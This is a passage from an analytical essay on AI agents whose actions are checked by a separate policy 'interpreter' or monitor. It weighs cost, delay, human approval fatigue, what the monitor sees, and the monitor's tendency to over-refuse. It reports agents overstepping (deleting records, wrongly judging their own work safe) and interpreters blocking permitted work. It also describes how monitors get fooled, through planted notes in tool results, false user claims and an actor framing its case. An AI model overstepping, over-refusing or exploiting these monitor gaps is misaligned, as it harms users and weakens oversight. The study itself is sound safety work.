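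The interpreter can also work while the action runs, so that the user waits only for whichever takes longer. A four-second review would add no delay to a 30-second test run. However, if the action finishes first, the interpreter can no longer prevent it. Running both at once is therefore suitable only when the software can undo the action or hold back its effects until the verdict arrives. Deleting a branch on a shared server takes a moment and may be irreversible, so the actor has to wait for the verdict before deleting it.

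Tiffany and colleagues propose a safer kind of overlap for Sapien. The actor would start as soon as the first part of the policy was ready, and the model would stay at least one stage ahead as it wrote the rest. Cursor's approach is simpler. It runs the interpreter over the same connection as the actor, which avoids the network round trip that a separate service would have added before every reviewed call.

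### What the computing costs

Kang and colleagues report that PolicyGuide's interpreter cost $0.34 per task in retail, $0.40 in airline bookings and $0.56 in telecom support. Its benefit depended heavily on the rules. A task counted as a success if the actor carried out a permitted request properly or refused a forbidden one.

In telecom, where the policy prescribes long sequences of troubleshooting steps, the success rate rose from 38% to 87%, at a cost of about $1.20 per additional success. In airline bookings it rose from 64% to 77.5%, at about $3 each. In retail it rose from 80% to 81%, a difference small enough to be chance. If that gain is real, each additional success cost nearly $40. Retail tasks still took 5.6 times as long. Most of the retail rules are conditions that can be checked in any order, so an interpreter that tracks the actor's place in a procedure helps little.

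Figures for the coding products are vaguer. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warned early users that the mode might have a small effect on token use, cost and delay. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the interpreter's tokens, which it describes as a small number per call, though it still pays for the computing. Some Codex customers have noticed the reviewer in their usage statistics. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one of them asks whether its activity counts against paid usage and whether they can turn it off.

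### Queues at a shared interpreter

A company with many agents may send all their requests to one interpreter. Suppose it can complete 10 reviews a second on average. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the length of each review varies at random, and the interpreter handles one at a time. The mean time from request to verdict is then

1 ÷ (reviews it can complete per second − requests per second)

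At 5 requests a second, the mean time is 0.2 seconds, half of which is the review. At 9 requests a second it is 1 second, and at 9.9 it is 10 seconds. That last 10% increase in load makes the mean time ten times longer because an interpreter that is busy 99% of the time has almost no spare time to clear a burst of requests. A team that measures the delay when traffic is light could badly underestimate it at peak hours.

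Blocked actors usually come back with another proposal, which adds to the load. If one request in twenty leads to a retry, 9 requests a second become 9.45, and the mean time rises from 1 second to 1.8. However, the formula exaggerates the longest queues. An actor waiting for a verdict usually proposes nothing else, so new requests arrive more slowly as the queue grows, but the company has more agents sitting idle.

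Selective referral greatly reduces the load on the interpreter. In Chen and colleagues' test, an actor took a step every 3.75 seconds. If it referred every step, it would send about 0.27 requests a second, and 19 such actors would produce 5 requests a second. If each referred only 7.2% of its steps, it would take 260. The company can also buy more capacity, though it then pays for computing that sits unused outside peak hours.

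Designers also have to decide what happens when the interpreter fails. PolicyGuide lets the actor carry on, so an outage removes the protection. When Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers, Claude Code instead starts new sessions with manual approval. That keeps a check in place, but the interpreter is then a person, who is much slower.

### The person who clicks "approve"

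If a person takes ten seconds to read and answer each prompt, the 720 referred actions in OpenAI's snapshot would take two hours, not counting the time the actor waits while the person is unavailable. An actor that takes a step every 3.75 seconds and refers 7.2% of its steps raises a prompt about every 52 seconds. Five such actors would give the person 50 seconds of reading in every 52, so the person could do nothing else, and the actors could soon work only as fast as the person answered. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with a model as reviewer stop for a human about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

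People can keep up with the prompts by reading them less carefully or by turning them off, and there are signs of both. Anthropic put the share of prompts that users approve at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

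Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The high approval rate for individual requests does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. A plan also probably contains more to disagree with, so attention may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that people exercise judgement when asked about something substantial, and that their time is better spent reviewing a plan than reviewing one more command in a long series.

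Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom an outside research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

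Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, with the same attention, the combined rate would have been 89.6%. On this evidence, having a tired person check after the interpreter adds a lot of delay and almost no protection.

The experiment probably understates how well people do on work they care about, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs. Those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers to begin with, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the interpreter stopped in the study. This matters because an interpreter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The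 planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike deleting a branch that "clean up old branches" might or might not cover. Even so, these weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. Manual approval is a poor standard for judging the interpreter's delay if the person isn't reading the prompts.

Anthropic also says that developers at companies using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than those without it. Developers who adopt it may already have been more productive, so the figure does not show how much time auto mode saves. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment as long as such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

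### What selective referral leaves unsolved

For ordinary programming, average delay is a weak objection to a separate interpreter. An interpreter that takes 0.046 seconds per action adds about 1% to a 3.75-second step, and it is much faster than a person. Writing a policy first adds a fixed delay that is still a problem for short tasks, but a company can avoid it by reviewing actions individually. A shared interpreter can also have queues at peak hours, which a company can avoid by paying for more capacity.

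Selective referral is fast because it leaves the actor to interpret the rules for the other 93% of its actions. This is acceptable when a sandbox or version control limits the damage, but it wasn't in AmPermBench, where the actor deleted stored records by editing ordinary project files and the interpreter never received the edits.

In a setting like that, the relevant figure is the delay from reviewing every action. With *r* at 1, the two-stage design would add 0.64 seconds per action, or 17% of a 3.75-second step. Over 10,000 actions, that adds an hour and 47 minutes to almost ten and a half hours. The delay could be acceptable for an overnight job, but a programmer waiting for the result might object to it. On ambiguous requests, the filter would probably flag more actions. If it flagged half, the delay would rise to 2.3 seconds per action, or 61% of the step.

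A guard as fast as Wen and colleagues' could check all 10,000 actions in about four and a half minutes. But in their simulation it blocked only 72% of the actions that would have broken the policy, and the share of tasks the agent completed without a violation rose from 10% to just 16%. Checking every action takes little time only if a quick and fairly shallow reading of the rules is good enough. A slower reading does not guarantee a better one, either, as Yang and colleagues found when they gave Codex a stronger reviewer.

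## Is a neutral interpreter who knows less better than a biased actor who knows more?

An airline's agent issues a command that books a seat and charges a customer's card. The airline's policy permits the command if the customer has just seen the details and said yes, but forbids it if the customer was only asking about prices. The command is identical in both cases, so an interpreter that sees only the command must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one. The actor knows which case it is in because it took part in the conversation.

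Separating interpretation from action takes the decision away from the party with the best information. An actor that leans towards permission makes mistakes, but a neutral interpreter that has to guess also makes them, and may not make fewer.

### What the missing history costs

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, put this objection into a theorem. Let A be the proposed call and H the history before it, meaning the conversation and earlier tool results. Let p(H, A) be the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. An interpreter that sees only A gives its own estimate of that probability. Its error is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 for a compliant call and 0 for a forbidden one. The lowest expected error it can achieve is

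E[p(H, A) × (1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

Here E is an average over all cases, and Var(p(H, A) | A) is the variance of p among the histories that lead to the same call. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for an interpreter that had read everything, and the second is the extra error from not seeing the history.

Suppose half of a set of identical booking calls follow consent, and consent alone determines whether a call is permitted. An interpreter with the history can judge every call correctly, so its error is zero. Without the history, its best estimate of the probability that a call is permitted is 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25. If 90% of the calls follow consent, the best estimate is 0.9 and the error falls to 0.09. But an interpreter that allows every call based on this estimate still fails to catch the 10% that are forbidden.

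This follows because, for any given call, p varies with the history, but the interpreter has to pick a single number. The mean of p over those histories gives the smallest average squared error, which equals the variance of p. More reasoning about the call can't reduce that error, because the call doesn't contain the missing information about the history. The extra error disappears only if every history that leads to the same call makes compliance equally likely.

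The theorem is a standard result in statistics, and it assumes an ideal reader, whom extra information never harms because they can ignore whatever is irrelevant or false. A language model may instead believe false information in the history. The theorem therefore measures what is lost by hiding the history, but not the harm that showing it could do.

How much an interpreter is limited by knowing less depends on the policy. Kang and colleagues divided the 167-line airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, into 43 requirements. An interpreter could check 14 of them from the tool call alone, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation. By their classification, 15 of the other 29 also require the dialogue, ten require earlier tool results (such as the customer's membership level), and four require both. Three classifications are debatable,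 but changing all three would still leave 26 requirements that an interpreter couldn't check from the tool call alone.

History also matters for reasons other than consent. Wen and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent whose policy allows one cake. Adding a cake to the basket violates the policy only if the agent has already added one.

### Taking the conversation away

The PolicyGuard interpreter reviews only calls that change data. It reads the whole conversation and the policy. In its main version, it also reads a checklist for the tool being called, which a model has drafted from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the actor what is missing. It is a different system from PolicyGuard-4B, the small guard that Wen and colleagues trained to return a single label.

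The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks. The actor should refuse the customer's request in 24 of them, and in the other 26 it should carry out a permitted request and follow the required steps. To measure the value of the dialogue, Kang and colleagues took a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist and removed everything the customer and the actor had said from the interpreter's input, leaving the policy, the tool calls and the tool results. GPT 5.4 served as both actor and interpreter.

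Success on the action tasks fell from 26% to zero in 104 runs. The policy requires an explicit yes before any change, and an interpreter that can't see the dialogue can't tell whether one was given. Success on the refusal tasks rose slightly, from 95.8% to 99.0%, so the interpreter without the dialogue would have scored higher on a test made up only of forbidden requests.

The 26% is also a poor result. With no interpreter, the same actor succeeded in 43% of runs on these tasks, according to the later PolicyGuide paper by Kang and colleagues. Even when it saw the whole conversation, the interpreter blocked a good deal of legitimate work. Adding the checklist raised success to 44%, so the interpreter needed help applying the policy as well as access to the dialogue. Even with the checklist, it could be absurdly literal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as both actor and interpreter, the interpreter once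 rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not simply answered "yes".

### Equal knowledge, different roles

An interpreter doesn't have to know less than the actor, since a designer can show it the same conversation. The designer can then ask what separation contributes when both have the same information.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with a self-check, in which the actor re-examines each change it proposes using the same policy and checklist. Their main measure is Pass^4, the share of tasks that succeed in all four trials. This is a demanding standard, since an actor that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each trial, would score only 41%. But an airline has little use for an agent that follows the refund policy three times out of four. The table gives the results for GPT 5.4, including those for ToolGuard, a set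 of checks written as ordinary code.

| Who checks the actor's calls | Overall Pass^4 | Refusal tasks passed (of 24) | Action tasks passed (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% | 18 | 5 |
| The actor itself | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| ToolGuard | 52% | 21 | 5 |
| PolicyGuard | 58% | 24 | 5 |

PolicyGuard raised reliability by 12 points, and the self-check raised it by 4. The 8-point difference is a reasonable estimate of what the separate role adds, because both used the same model, policy, checklist and conversation. But the difference amounts to only four tasks, and Kang and colleagues tried the self-check with one model and one set of instructions.

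The evidence that PolicyGuard improves on having no interpreter is firmer. It gained 6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the gain pooled across all three models is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The gain was statistically clear on refusals, but the pooled difference on action tasks was well within the range of chance.

Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison with PolicyGuide, the same group's later system, which uses a flowchart of company procedures. In the airline tasks, Pass^4 was 48% when the flowchart was in the actor's own instructions and 62% when a separate interpreter used it. The corresponding figures were 32.5% and 67.5% in telecom support, and 35% and 72.5% in retail. In retail, the actor with the flowchart also did worse than an actor with no help (57.5%). However, the separate interpreter also guided the actor from step to step, so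 separation alone may not explain these gaps.

Khullar and colleagues measured how much a model's leniency towards its own work weakens its judgement. When GPT-5 rated code changes in a fresh conversation, a random change that passed its tests had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a random one that failed. When the model wrote and rated each change in the same reply, that chance fell to 89%, mostly because it gave incorrect changes higher scores. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions when the code was their own. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

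An actor's extra knowledge is therefore worth less than it seems, because its judgement is most distorted when its own work is bad. But this supports using a fresh interpreter who has the full history, not one who knows little.

### ToolGuard, and what the comparison tests

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolGuard, in which a model converts a policy document into code, with one guard for each tool. Each guard runs before its tool. If it finds a violation, the actor receives an explanation and must revise its plan.

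These guards appeared to work poorly when dialogue was missing. With ToolGuard, Sonnet 4.6's overall Pass^4 fell from 72% to 58%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 48% to 44%. Sonnet's successes on the action tasks fell from 13 to 5. Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, depending on the actor, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%, but PolicyGuard blocked more of the attempts made in refusal tasks.

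Zwerdling and colleagues designed ToolGuard so that a guard can read a call's arguments and the conversation, and can look up records such as the number of seats left on a flight. Kang and colleagues describe it as seeing only the arguments, because the guards they ran received no chat history, though the PolicyGuide paper acknowledges that ToolGuard can use conversation history. The comparison is therefore evidence about one set of airline guards, and it doesn't show that rules written as code must ignore the dialogue.

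Faulty code may also account for some of the blocking. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand, and the best generated guards passed 82% of them when a person had matched the policy to the tools and 75% when a model had. Permitted cases failed more often than forbidden ones. Success rose from 45% to 68.5% in their trial with a live agent, but the trial could not have revealed this problem because all 22 tasks were requests that the policy forbids.

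Code still has an advantage that a model lacks. Once a guard is correct, the actor can't argue with it.

### Why show the interpreter less?

If the interpreter reads what the actor writes, it may accept the actor's account of the case. Anthropic worries about an actor that describes its target as "definitely agent-owned" when nobody has checked. PolicyGuard made this kind of mistake. Across the three actors, its main version let through two calls in the refusal tasks, and both times it had relied on something the actor wrote. In one, the actor claimed that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it named a flight that did not exist on that date. The airline's booking system rejected both calls, so they did no harm.

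The designers of deployed interpreters have drawn different conclusions from this risk. All the systems in the table take the user's request into account, but they differ in what other information they use.

| Interpreter | Actor's prose | Tool results | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Removed | Removed | Software supplies some, such as whether a repository is public |
| Codex Auto-review | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning left out | Relevant ones included | Read-only checks, rarely used |
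| Cursor Auto-review | Not stated | Not stated | Can open and search files in the workspace |
| PolicyGuard | Included | Included | None |

Anthropic tested its choice by adding the actor's prose and tool results to the interpreter's input, and performance fell on its collection of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the actor less room to frame its action. It also tried removing the user's messages, giving the interpreter only the tool calls. That version had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

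In both the test with tool calls alone and the airline experiment, an interpreter that could not see consent blocked too much. The other result is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the drop, the collection is small, and the test added prose and tool results together. The drop might have come from the actor's persuasion, the length of the transcript, or only one of the two additions.

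It may also not carry over to other kinds of work. A programmer's instruction, such as "force-push this branch", usually makes sense by itself, but an airline customer's "yes" depends on the actor's question. An interpreter that saw only the customer's messages could not tell whether the yes covered a $50 bag or a $500 fare. Without tool results, it would also lack evidence for 14 of the 43 airline requirements. Anthropic accepts a smaller loss of this kind. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", its interpreter can't tell whether the actor found that name in a query or made it up.

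In return, Anthropic gets protection against planted instructions, which mostly reach an agent through tool results. In its example, a file tells the actor to send the project's secret settings to an outside address. The interpreter doesn't need to see the file, because the user never asked for anything like the transfer. This works when the action itself looks wrong, but it doesn't help with deleting a colleague's branch, because that command looks ordinary.

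### Trusting sources differently

An interpreter can also be shown information but told not to trust all of it. PolicyGuard is instructed to trust only values that tool results confirm, not what a user claims. Kang and colleagues tested this by having the simulated customer insist that a supervisor had already approved the request. PolicyGuard's Pass^4 on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%, still above the actor's 75% when working alone.

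Kang and colleagues also planted a false note in the tool results, saying that an administrator had pre-approved the account. A call that would change data reached the booking system in 2 of 96 runs with PolicyGuard and 11 of 96 without it. They caution that this resistance is specific to the text they planted. The rule separates users' claims from tool results, but it offers no way to identify a sentence that an attacker has inserted into a genuine record.

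Under PolicyGuide's more precise rule, facts and eligibility count only if tool results confirm them, and the customer's choices and consent count only if they appear in the customer's own messages. Simulated customers who falsely claimed eligibility succeeded in 8.7% of attacks with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20% with no interpreter. The attack set has only 20 tasks, so the gap between the two interpreters is weak evidence that PolicyGuide resists these attacks better.

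Another approach is to give the interpreter facts that never pass through the actor. This was the main change Anthropic made in response to Apollo Research's attacks, after which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software now shows the interpreter the state of the repository. Before code leaves the machine, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. According to Anthropic, the same transfer can be routine or a leak depending on the destination. The interpreter received new rules about sensitive data at the same time, so facts about the environment may not account for the whole improvement. Still, this is the most promising answer to the objection, because it tells the interpreter more without exposing it to the actor's framing.

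In the branch example, software could give the interpreter each branch's author, the date of its last change and whether its work is already in the main version. The interpreter would then know whose branches the command would delete, but neither it nor the actor would know what the user meant by "old". Most of the oversteps that Yang and colleagues collected were of this kind, and the sensible course in such cases is to ask the user.

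### How much bias is knowledge worth?

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. A principal, such as an employer, needs a decision that suits the circumstances. An agent knows the circumstances but wants something slightly different. The principal can either let the agent decide or make the decision itself with less information. Bengt Holmström developed the standard model for letting the agent decide within limits, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what happens when the agent can only give advice.

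Suppose a customer-service agent awards refunds. The correct refund, in hundreds of dollars, is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and the loss from a wrong refund is the square of the error. The actor knows the correct amount but is biased toward pleasing customers, so it always pays *b* too much. If the actor decides the refund, the average loss is *b*².

A neutral party that knows nothing about the case does best by always paying the average, 0.5. Its loss is the variance of the correct amount, which is 1/12, or 0.083. The biased actor's loss is *b*², so the two do equally well when *b*² = 1/12, at *b* = 0.289. The actor could therefore overpay every customer by nearly $29 and still do no worse than a neutral party that pays everyone $50.

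The neutral party can consult the actor, but the actor's bias limits how much this helps. The actor would inflate exact figures if the neutral party believed them, so only vague reports are credible. At *b* = 0.1, the most informative credible report is whether the correct refund is below or above 0.3. The neutral party then pays 0.15 or 0.65, for an average loss of 0.031. This is better than deciding with no report, but it is about three times the loss of 0.010 from letting the actor decide.

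Holmström lets the actor decide under a limit. In this example, the best limit is a ceiling of 1 − *b* on any refund, which reduces the loss to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Actor's bias *b* | Actor decides | Actor decides under the best ceiling | Neutral party hears the actor's advice | Neutral party knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
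| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a ceiling, the actor is at least as good as the uninformed neutral party until its bias reaches 0.5. A sandbox works in much the same way because it leaves the actor free within a hard limit.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This raises a concern about the coding products, where the actor proposes and the interpreter can only allow or refuse.

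### Where the model fails to fit

The model captures the basic trade-off, but several of its assumptions favour the actor. It compares a fully informed actor with a neutral party that has no information of its own. If the neutral party could find out from the company's records whether the correct refund was above or below 0.5, its loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.021, and the break-even bias would halve, from 0.289 to 0.144. The loss here is the variance that remains after the neutral party has seen its evidence, much like the quantity in Kang and colleagues' theorem. Each reliable fact that an interpreter obtains independently lowers the bias above which separation reduces the loss.

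Real actors also know less than the one in the model. Ji and colleagues found that agents often go ahead when an instruction fits several targets, and an actor that guesses makes errors from missing information as well as from bias.

Squared loss also fits poorly because it treats errors of the same size in either direction as equally bad. Wrongly deleting a production database is far worse than wrongly blocking its deletion, and in such cases even a slight bias towards permission can do more damage than *b*² suggests. The model also gives the actor a constant bias, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that ratings of bad work were inflated the most. In their simulation of confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but at 0 when the disclosure was its own.

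Finally, a refund can be any amount, but an interpreter mostly says yes or no. The economics paper *Accept or Reject* analyses yes-or-no decisions and gets a different result from Dessein's. When the principal has no information of its own, asking the agent for a recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide. The agent recommends some bad projects, but also enough good ones that it makes sense for the principal to follow its advice.

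An interpreter that relies only on the actor's account adds delay and, if Dessein's model is right, no protection. To be useful, it needs evidence that the actor doesn't control, such as the user's messages, the contents of a script or who owns a branch. Dessein's finding is a weaker argument against these products for the same reason, because an interpreter that reads a script before the script runs is better informed than the veto holder in Dessein's model.

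Nobody has measured an AI agent's bias and an interpreter's ignorance on a common scale, so 0.289 is an illustration, not a threshold a company could apply. The model still suggests that separation is more attractive the more strongly the actor's interests favor a lenient reading and the easier it is to supply the interpreter with the relevant facts from elsewhere.

### Chevron and Loper Bright

American law has tried both letting judges interpret statutes and letting federal agencies do it. Congress writes statutes with gaps, and agencies have to act under those statutes. An agency knows its field better than a judge does, but it also has programmes to run and may prefer a reading that gives it more power.

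For forty years, courts mostly accepted the agency's reading of a statute. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency had treated a whole factory as one "stationary source" of air pollution, so a company could add a polluting unit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant to compensate. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test. Courts had to follow the statute if it clearly answered the question, but if it was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have chosen another. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court applied this rule to statutes that define the limits of an agency's own authority.

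The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A fisheries agency had required operators of herring boats to pay for the observers they carried. The statute allowed the agency to require observers, but did not specify who should pay for them in that fishery. The majority held that judges must decide independently what a statute means and may not defer to an agency just because the text is ambiguous.

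The justices disagreed about what kind of knowledge the task requires. Chief Justice Roberts, for the majority, argued that resolving ambiguity in a statute is a legal skill, which courts have and agencies don't. An agency's reading might still persuade judges, especially where it rested on facts within the agency's expertise. Justice Kagan, for the three dissenters, replied that many of these gaps are not really legal questions. One of her examples was whether a particular chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological medicines, which skill in reading statutes does little to answer.

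They also disagreed about bias. Roberts wrote that deference is perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own power. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, added that *Chevron* tilted cases towards one party, the government. Kagan doubted that judges were neutral, since they have policy preferences too and, unlike agencies, do not answer to an elected president. She cited research suggesting that partisan differences between judges had mattered less when they applied *Chevron*.

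We can't tell from forty years of *Chevron* whose readings were better, because there is no independent record of a statute's correct meaning to check them against. But the disagreement about expertise applies fairly well to AI agents. A fresh reader can judge as well as the actor whether "clean up" authorises a deletion, because that depends on what someone meant. Whether a branch contains unfinished work is a technical question, closer to Kagan's protein example, and an interpreter without access to the repository can do little to answer it. Kagan's point about judges also applies, since an interpreter that runs on a model may have biases of its own.

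Under *Loper Bright*, courts also consider the agency's reasons without being bound by them. Codex's reviewer is closer to this than Claude Code's interpreter, because it reads the actor's visible messages. But a court has months to decide and hears from an opponent motivated to expose weak arguments, while an interpreter usually has a few seconds and hears only from the actor. Anthropic's decision to withhold the actor's prose from the interpreter is therefore easier to defend than it would be in a courtroom.

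Under the ruling, Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and the court then checks that the agency stayed within the grant. A user can delegate in the same way by telling the actor to delete whichever of the user's own merged branches it thinks are no longer needed. The actor, which has seen the branches, decides which ones are obsolete. The interpreter only has to confirm that they are merged and belong to the user, both of which it can check in the repository.

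## Does an interpreter that pays nothing for refusing refuse too much?

Even an interpreter that can look up who owns a branch will sometimes be unsure whether the user wanted it deleted. Wrongly blocking the deletion loses the user some time, but the interpreter gets blamed only for wrongly allowing it. The interpreter therefore has a reason to refuse whenever it is in doubt.

### How much doubt justifies a block

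Let *p* be the probability that an action violates the policy, *R* the cost of a wrong refusal and *H* the cost of a harm let through. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which rearranges to

*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*)

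The right-hand side is the blocking threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the interpreter should block only actions that are more likely than not to be violations. If a harm is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091. If *R* is zero, the threshold is zero, and any doubt is enough to refuse.

An interpreter that gives *R* some weight, but too little, can still refuse too much. Suppose a harm is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, but the interpreter counts only a tenth of *R*. Its threshold for blocking an action falls from 9.1% to 1%, so it wrongly blocks every action between the two.

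A low threshold for blocking is correct, though, when the possible harm is large. An interpreter can also be mistaken in most of its blocks without being too strict. Suppose it reviews 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, with the error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code (0.4% false positives and 17% misses). It wrongly blocks about 40 harmless actions and correctly blocks about 8 dangerous ones, so about five out of six blocks are mistakes. The blocks are still worth having if a harm is more than about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the harm would have to be about 48 times as bad.

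By the same arithmetic, if 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, Claude Code's reasoning stage avoids roughly 800 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. The stricter fast filter alone would be better only if allowing one dangerous action were as bad as nearly 800 false blocks.

How much time a wrong refusal wastes depends on the job. Anthropic puts the loss at a single retry, after which the actor usually finds another way. At ten seconds per retry, 40 wrong refusals would waste less than seven minutes. But *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready by morning. A wrong refusal at 11 p.m. that the agent couldn't get around might have wasted most of the night.

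### Does a model bear any costs?

A model doesn't lose its job over a deleted database or an evening's work when it refuses. Taken literally, then, the objection fails, because with both *R* and *H* at zero the interpreter has no reason to prefer either mistake. But developers implicitly weight each mistake when they write the instructions, choose the training examples and decide what to measure.

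The prompts for Claude Code's two stages differ only in the final instruction, and their results show how much instructions can matter. The fast first-stage filter, which is instructed to block when in doubt, flags about twenty times as many permitted calls as the full pipeline blocks. Some of that difference must come from the second stage's reasoning rather than the change in emphasis.

Examples can make an interpreter refuse more often, even if nobody intends it. *SkillShield* (2026) compares two ways of producing security rules for coding agents, using 731 harmless programming tasks and six models. With rules written in advance, the models refused 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks on average. With rules distilled from records of past failures, they refused more, averaging 1.49% in the worst configuration and reaching 16.3% for one model with one set of rules. The rules written in advance usually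 named specific command patterns, while those drawn from failures relied on broader signs that harmless tasks can share.

One would expect this from a record that contains only failures. Such a record has plenty of information about *H* and none about *R*, because nobody files an incident report when work is wrongly refused. *SkillShield* gives its rules to the actor rather than to an interpreter, but a company that wrote an interpreter's policy from its incident log would have the same problem.

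Evaluation can have the same effect if it counts only misses. The Claude Opus 5.5 interpreter that Yang and colleagues tried would have scored well on that measure, but it missed almost nothing only because it declined to answer. ToolGuard's trial with a live agent contained only forbidden requests, so it also could not show whether the system refused permitted ones.

### Telling the interpreter what mistakes cost

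A natural solution is to state *R* and *H* in the prompt and let the interpreter work out the rest. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this on code review, using two proposed changes, or patches, for each of 360 reported software issues. One patch had passed an automated test suite and the other had failed it. Four reviewers, based on models from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, estimated the probability that a patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it.

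The main comparison used 400 patches. Each reviewer judged every patch twice, with identical evidence but different prompts. One prompt described accepting a failing patch and rejecting a good one as equally bad. The other described the first mistake as ten times as bad as the second, and gave the resulting threshold of 0.091. This difference should have changed the threshold but not the reviewer's estimate of the chance of failure, because the patch was just as likely to fail under either prompt.

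The estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Most of this was ordinary inconsistency, since the reviewers also gave different answers when they saw the same prompt twice. The remaining 2.0 to 6.8 points were statistically clear for three of the four reviewers. Mistral's reviewer seems to have been influenced by the threshold printed in the prompt. When it had a reassuring signal from a second model, it gave that exact number as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, but never did so in the matching cases where the prompt didn't contain the number.

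If the objection is right, a reviewer facing a heavy penalty for misses should exaggerate the risk. In a smaller controlled comparison, three of the four reviewers instead lowered their estimates by 7 to 10 points on average, and the fourth reviewer's estimates barely changed.

The reviewers' decisions under the 10:1 penalty were worse than refusing everything. Rejecting both patches for an issue carries a penalty of 1 for losing the good patch, while the reviewers' decisions averaged between 1.37 and 3.74 per issue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the worst result and must have accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches. Given their own estimates, three of the reviewers followed the threshold in 88% to 98% of cases, so the main problem was the estimates.

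Kudum and colleagues then had the reviewer estimate the risk without seeing any costs. A second model supplied its own score, and ordinary code combined the two and applied the threshold. With equal costs, this arrangement accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, less than rejecting everything would lose. At a cost ratio of 10:1, it accepted none.

The models accepted too many patches when they weighed the errors themselves. The code weighed both kinds of error correctly but refused every patch, because the estimates were too weak to show that any was safe enough. Half the patches were bad by design, so an estimate had to lower the odds of failure from 1:1 to below 1:10 before the code could accept a patch. An interpreter reviewing ordinary agent traffic starts with much lower odds of harm. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the evidence has to raise those odds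 about a hundredfold to justify a block under the same weights. Blanket refusal is therefore a greater risk where violations are common or the harm is enormous.

The experiment tested judgements about whether code works, which may differ from judgements about permission. It also changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so it can't show which of them affected the estimates.

### How much work do refusals lose?

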